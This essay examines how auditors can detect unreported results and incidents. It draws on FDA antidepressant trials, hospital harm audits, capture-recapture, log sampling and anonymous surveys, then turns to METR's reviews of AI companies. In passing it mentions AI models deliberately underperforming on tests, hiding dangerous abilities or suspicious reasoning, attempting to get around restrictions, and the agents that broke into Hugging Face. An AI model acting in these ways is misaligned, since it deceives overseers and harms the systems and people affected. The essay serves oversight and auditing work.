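An auditor with a complete list of the studies a company began can compare it with what the company published and see which ones are missing, without inferring anything from the pattern of the published results. Complete lists are rare, but medicine has one for new drugs. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so the company can't later hide the trial or change what it was meant to measure.

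### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's files. They then searched the medical journals for a published account of each trial.

| FDA's view of the trial | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
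|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive, compared with 51% of all the trials in the FDA's files. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the published trials than in the full set. Turner and his colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or the journals had rejected them.

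The statistical tests of published results would have been a poor substitute for the FDA's list. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* drew funnel plots of the published trials for 12 drugs, and on visual inspection none of the plots had the lopsided shape that missing small studies tend to cause.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. Journals had published all 15 positive trials accurately. Seven of the 15 negative trials had been published as negative, and six had not been published. The other two had appeared only in a combined paper, which highlighted a positive result that depended on a different way of handling patients who dropped out.

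By the follow-up's count, journals accurately reported 47% of the negative trials of the newer drugs, up from 11% for the older ones. They overstated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 on a standard scale, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs, and the overstatement disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Five of the six unpublished trials tested a single drug, vilazodone, so one company's decisions account for much of the remaining problem.

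The rules had changed between the two groups of drugs. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 law required companies to register many trials and post their results publicly. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major part in the improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants could have produced much of it even without the rules. Enforcement was also weak. Regulators had left over $5 billion in fines uncollected, and many journals that supported registration still published trials registered late or not at all.

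### What a register of AI tests would record

AI developers could keep a similar list of their own tests, tracking each one from its preregistered plan to the end.

| Entry in the register | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| The question, the model version and the pass mark, dated before the first run | Whether the team changed the question or the pass mark after seeing results |
| Every run, including crashes and trial attempts | Whether the published runs are all the runs |
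| The stopping rule, which says when testing ends | Whether the team stopped at a lucky moment |
| Each excluded run, with the reason | Whether the same reason would have removed a good result |
| Who made each decision, and whether they had seen the scores | Whom to interview |
| Where the result went | Whether it reached executives, a regulator or the public |

The rule for when to stop testing can matter as much as the pass mark. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of runs, and a developer allows at most 2%. If the team checks the results only after 200 runs, the model has about a 10% chance of passing. If the team also checks after the first 50 runs, and stops there if no more than one has failed, the chance rises to about 42%. In the second case, a system card could truthfully report one failure in 50 runs, but readers would need to know the stopping rule to see that the team would have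 kept testing after two failures.

A register that staff fill in by hand will have gaps, so auditors need a second record to compare it with. Testing uses computing power, and the systems that allocate it keep their own logs. If the register lists 900 runs of a test and the computing logs show 1,400, auditors can ask about the other 500. Late entries are harder to catch. A company can reduce suspicion that it wrote or changed plans after testing began by giving an outside body a dated, encrypted copy of each plan beforehand. The encryption protects the company's secrets, and the dated copy prevents it from rewriting the plan unnoticed.

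Medicine also offers a model for publication review. In a scheme called Registered Reports, which more than 300 journals had adopted or offered by late 2021, referees judge a study's question and methods before the study begins, and the journal then makes a preliminary decision. An AI company could do the same with its own research. If reviewers had approved the method of a study on the chatbot's effect on hiring before it began, they would find it harder to object to that method when the results were bad. They could still remove dangerous details or trade secrets.

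A register can't show tests that nobody began. For those, auditors would still need the log of refused research proposals.

### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

Incidents are unplanned, so they cannot be registered in advance, but an auditor with two incomplete lists can estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose staff report 40 incidents in a year. Reviewers who have not seen those reports search the system logs and find 50 incidents, of which staff had reported ten, or 20%. If staff reported the same share of all incidents, there were 200 in total, including 120 on neither list.

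**Estimated total = 40 × 50 / 10 = 200**

The two lists together contain 80 different incidents, so an estimated 120 are missing from both. The method is called *capture-recapture* because biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and counting how many are caught again. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* applied it to deaths missing from both official and church records. Its formula multiplies the number found only in one source by the number found only in the other, then divides by the number found in both. Here that also gives 120 (30 × 40 / 10).

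With only ten matches, the estimate could be far off by chance. A standard calculation gives a range of roughly 110 to 270 incidents. The range assumes the two sources are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second.

Real sources often depend on each other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from Norway. When the police and labour inspectors hear of a death at work, the doctor who examines the body probably hears of it too, and so records the death as work-related. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who reports an incident may also label it in the log, which makes it easy for reviewers to find.

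Even two teams that never communicate can miss the same incidents if some are hard for anyone to notice. The true number of incidents in this example is 250.

| | Incidents | Staff report | Reviewers find | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 30 | 40 | 24 |
| Subtle | 200 | 10 | 10 | 0 or 1 |
| Total | 250 | 40 | 50 | 24 or 25 |

The lists are as long as before, but they overlap more, which reduces the estimate to just over 80, a third of the true number. Together they contain about 65 different incidents, which seems to be roughly 80% of the total but is really about a quarter. They include 46 of the 50 obvious incidents but only about 20 of the 200 subtle ones. An incident that left no trace in the logs and that no employee saw would not affect the calculation.

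The estimate can also be too high. If staff don't report incidents they expect the monitoring software to catch, too few incidents will appear on both lists. Poor matching has the same effect. If 16 incidents are on both lists but the reviewers recognise only 10 of them, because an engineer and a log describe the same event differently, the estimate rises from 125 to 200.

An auditor can't test for dependence with only two lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. For an AI company, customer complaints could be the third. The Bohol researchers instead combined two official lists that depended heavily on each other and compared the result with the church records. In most companies, obvious incidents probably reach every list more often than subtle ones, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a likely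 minimum.

### What hospitals find when they check the records

Hospitals have often compared what staff report with what patients' records show. At the university hospital in Linköping, Sweden, reviewers drew 20 patient records at random every month for four years. Two nurses spent up to 20 minutes screening each record for signs of harm, and a doctor made the final decision with them. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, found 271 cases in which medical care had harmed a patient, of which staff had reported 17. In eight of the 271 cases, the care contributed to the patient's death.

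*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals with four reporting systems for staff reports, legal claims, and formal and informal patient complaints. In the United States, the health department's inspector general traced cases of harm among Medicare patients from October 2018.

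| Patients | Cases of harm in the records | Cases the hospital's own systems had captured |
|---|---|---|
| One Swedish hospital, 2009–2012 | 271 | 17 (6%) |
| 14 Dutch hospitals, 2004 | 498 | 18 (4%) |
| US Medicare patients, October 2018 | 266 | 94 (35%) |

The American systems had missed 49% of the cases, and the inspector general couldn't tell whether they had caught another 16%, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). The American figure for cases caught includes those found by other kinds of surveillance as well as staff reports, which may partly explain why it is so much higher than the European ones.

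Staff at these hospitals reported many problems. The Swedish hospital received 24,834 reports over the four years, and the Dutch hospitals received more than 9,000 usable reports and complaints in one year. Many concerned near misses, poor communication or departures from procedure rather than the injuries reviewers were looking for. A company can therefore receive many incident reports and still miss most of the harm.

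Reports may be missing for reasons other than fear of blame. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that staff often did not think of an event as harm because their hospital defined harm narrowly, or they said that recording it was not standard practice. An AI company could have the same problem if, for example, its engineers see a model's attempt to get around a restriction as an ordinary bug.

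Incident reports and patient records also differ in the kinds of problem they contain. According to *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, problems with diagnosis or assessment made up 0.8% of the incident reports it studied but 16% of the problems found in the records of patients who had died. The two sets of patients differed, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in the problems they experienced. Even so, a hospital that set its priorities by counting incident reports would probably neglect diagnosis.

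The American figures suggest that hospitals can improve. In 2012 the inspector general had found that hospitals missed 86% of such events, as TechTarget points out. These rates don't apply directly to AI companies, whose software automatically records far more. But a company could use the same method to find out how much its own reporting system misses.

### Drawing a sample of the logs

The Swedish reviewers read only 960 records, but they drew them at random, so they could estimate harm among the patients whose records they hadn't read. The hospital had 128,100 comparable admissions in those years. At the rate in the sample, about 36,000 cases of harm would have occurred among them. This estimate doesn't depend on two sources being independent, but it misses any harm that nobody wrote in the records.

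An AI company can do the same with its logs. Reading a random sample works well for common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If reviewers read 300 random sessions and find no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 incidents in 100,000 sessions. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, they would have to read about 30,000 sessions without finding any incidents.

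Reviewers can do better by reading more of the sessions that look suspicious, as long as they also read some that don't. Suppose a monitoring program flags 1,000 of 100,000 sessions. Reviewers read 200 of the flagged sessions and find incidents in half of them, so the flagged group probably contains about 500. They also read 500 of the unflagged sessions and find two incidents. At that rate of 0.4%, the 99,000 unflagged sessions probably contain about 400 more. If the reviewers had checked only the flagged sessions, they would have missed nearly half the incidents. Because the estimate for the unflagged group is based on only two incidents, the true number there could be anywhere from about 50 to 1,400, so the next step would be to read more unflagged sessions.

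The auditor should draw the sample herself from a complete index. If the company picks the sessions or leaves some systems out of the index, her calculations apply only to what the company chose to show her.

### Asking staff anonymously

An anonymous staff survey may reveal things that logs can't, such as a manager telling someone to leave a result out of a report. Anonymity makes it less risky for staff to report this. It also prevents the company from going back to people whose answers it dislikes, which Anthropic did with five of the 16 staff it surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6.

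In a team of 16, though, a manager may recognise a person from her job title or her turn of phrase. One solution is to randomise some of the answers. The survey asks, "In the past year, have you seen someone leave an unwelcome test result out of a report because of what it showed?" Each person first tosses a coin in private, then answers "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether a particular person who answered "yes" has seen such an omission.

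The total still gives a rough estimate. If 200 people answer, about 100 will say "yes" because of the coin. Suppose 120 say "yes". The extra 20 come from the roughly 100 who answered honestly, which suggests that about 20% of staff have seen a result left out. The coin adds so much noise that the true figure could be anywhere from 6% to 34%, so the method suits a whole company better than a single team.

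A survey can't establish how many results were omitted, because forty employees may all have seen the same omission or each may have seen a different one. People can also hold back if they don't trust the promise of anonymity, so an outside body should run the survey and keep the answers. A large gap between the survey results and what was reported through the official channel would give an auditor a reason to look further, even if the survey can't show where.

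### What METR has obtained from AI companies

These methods all need access that the company controls. METR has published the terms of several of its assessments, so readers can see how that access has changed since 2025.

| Assessment | What METR saw | Contact with staff | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | The model and its reasoning | Written answers to a checklist | OpenAI had to approve the report |
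| Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, October 2025 | The unredacted report and other internal documents | Checklist answers, calls and one private interview | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Four companies' most capable internal models and unpublished information | Written questionnaire | Each company approved the use of its own secrets, but not the report |
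| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, a version with fewer safeguards, and its reasoning | Updated questionnaire answers | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | About 1,300 records of agents' work | Staff answered questions during six days on site | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |

For GPT-5, METR introduced an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions that the company must confirm or deny with a short explanation. METR hasn't published OpenAI's answers, but it has published a similar list that it later gave to Anthropic. One assumption on that list is that the developer has not trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Another is that nobody has seen the model deliberately do badly on tests. There is also a catch-all assumption that the company knows of no other unshared information that researchers would consider essential.

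A checklist like this makes it harder to mislead by omission. A company that leaves a bad result out of a report has made no false statement, but it makes one if it then confirms the catch-all item. The checklist also puts the company's answers in writing, and METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read them.

According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Readers have to take this partly on trust, because the published report left out some of the evidence. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that it omitted further details and the specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report. He added that the omissions did not affect METR's conclusions.

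### The answer that changed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows why written answers need checking. Anthropic's report argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage, partly because they could not reliably hide their reasoning on complex tasks. That argument is weaker if training had penalised the models for writing down suspicious thoughts, because they might have learned to leave such thoughts out.

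Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the first answer was dishonest. The company apparently hadn't looked hard enough, and without METR's second question the mistake would have stayed in the evidence.

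METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. One interview with someone willing to talk is weak evidence that nobody at the company would have disagreed with it.

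METR could check the redactions more thoroughly than most reviewers can because it had both the full report and the public version. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred. It judged that the cuts protected commercial secrets or prevented misuse, and that only one group of them was relevant to its assessment. Readers of the public version could not have checked any of this. The confidentiality agreement between METR and Anthropic allowed Anthropic to review METR's text, but Anthropic made no changes.

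METR reviewed two 2026 risk reports on Claude Opus 4.6, both of which Anthropic planned to revise after seeing METR's comments. For each, METR published one review of the original report and another of the revised draft, and recommended the first review to readers. This practice is useful because readers who see only a review of the final version don't learn what problems the company corrected.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low in all three reports, but in two of them it relied partly on later events. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion about sabotage if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to decide before a release will not have this evidence.

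### A report that companies could not veto

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR tested the companies' best internal models, wrote a private report for each company and then wrote a public one about all four. The companies could stop METR from publishing their non-public information, but they had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before it came out, and METR made small edits in response.

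METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than reviewing single models as they launch. Regular assessments also make selective reporting easier to detect, because a company can choose which models to release, and so which ones a launch review covers, but has less control over what an assessor finds on a fixed date.

METR acknowledged that any company could have left the pilot before approving the use of its information, and that METR would not have told the public. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any company left. Letting companies leave this way creates a selection effect. If six companies joined such a pilot and the two with the worst results left, an accurate report on the other four would make the industry look safer than it was.

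METR said that companies had removed a number of interesting supporting details, and it mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It said that its work depends on good relationships with them, and that this had influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions.

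### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor, spent two days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI then invited them back for two more two-day visits. On the second visit, they asked how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them. Before the third, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set. If the investigators had published after the first visit, they would have relied on a sample whose gaps they didn't yet understand.

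The agreement covered seven questions about what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's handling of the investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR proposes a much broader scope for such investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run all the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. It also wants them to assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

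OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. In response to OpenAI's other comments, METR also corrected the report and edited it for "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". METR said in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected how it drafted, edited and redacted the report. It stood by its conclusions on the seven questions.

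### Can a reviewer afford to offend the company?

A reader who commented on the Frontier Risk Report summed up the problem, writing, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts access and free use of models. It used about $400,000 worth of free model credits in the Hugging Face investigation. A developer that disliked a report could refuse METR's next request for access, leaving it with much less to study.

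METR can reasonably defend accepting review before publication, because companies will not show outsiders technical secrets that the outsiders are free to publish. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and not judge the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review, and it was free to publish anything based only on public information. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on secrets.

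Because of that candour, readers know which way the terms are likely to bias a report, so praise in it deserves more caution than criticism does. They don't know how large the effect is. A reviewer who doesn't press a marginal point, to keep her access, may be making the right decision for safety if her next visit uncovers something worse. But a reader who sees only the published reports can't judge whether she was right.

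An experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, suggests that such incentives can be changed. Factories there had chosen and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution. METR already takes no fee, so random assignment and repeated checks are the more relevant parts for AI. Both would reduce a company's power to punish a critical reviewer by choosing someone else.

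### Audit standards and legal requirements

"Independent review" can mean anything from a two-day visit to a permanent office in the building, so a company can claim it after little scrutiny. AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 after leaving OpenAI, has proposed four *AI Assurance Levels* to distinguish these cases. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they verify a company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. AVERI recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's six days at OpenAI were much closer to the first level than to the fourth. No company is required to meet any of the levels.

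Existing laws require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but a developer can report that none were. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for independent outside evaluators of the riskiest models. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

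Some legislators want to require outside audits by law, as in Illinois' SB 315. Whether such a requirement reveals hidden findings depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see, whether the company can edit the auditor's report, and how the law is enforced. In *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, the HHS inspector general identified 15 cases of harm that hospitals had recorded internally and were required to report to the authorities, of which they had reported five. The FDA gets fuller records because a drug company can't sell a new drug without its approval, whereas AI developers can release a model without METR's approval.

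In September 2026, AI companies promised to embed outside reviewers. Those promises have so far produced contracts, such as Anthropic's with METR and OpenAI's with METR and three other assessors. If OpenAI kept a register of tests and shared it, its terms would let an assessor compare the register with a system card. But she couldn't ask the whole staff an anonymous question without OpenAI's permission, and she can't read Slack, so she couldn't find a result that engineers had discussed only there. Staff who are allowed to speak to her may also be careful about what they say, since OpenAI dismissed its main technical contact for METR six weeks before it signed.
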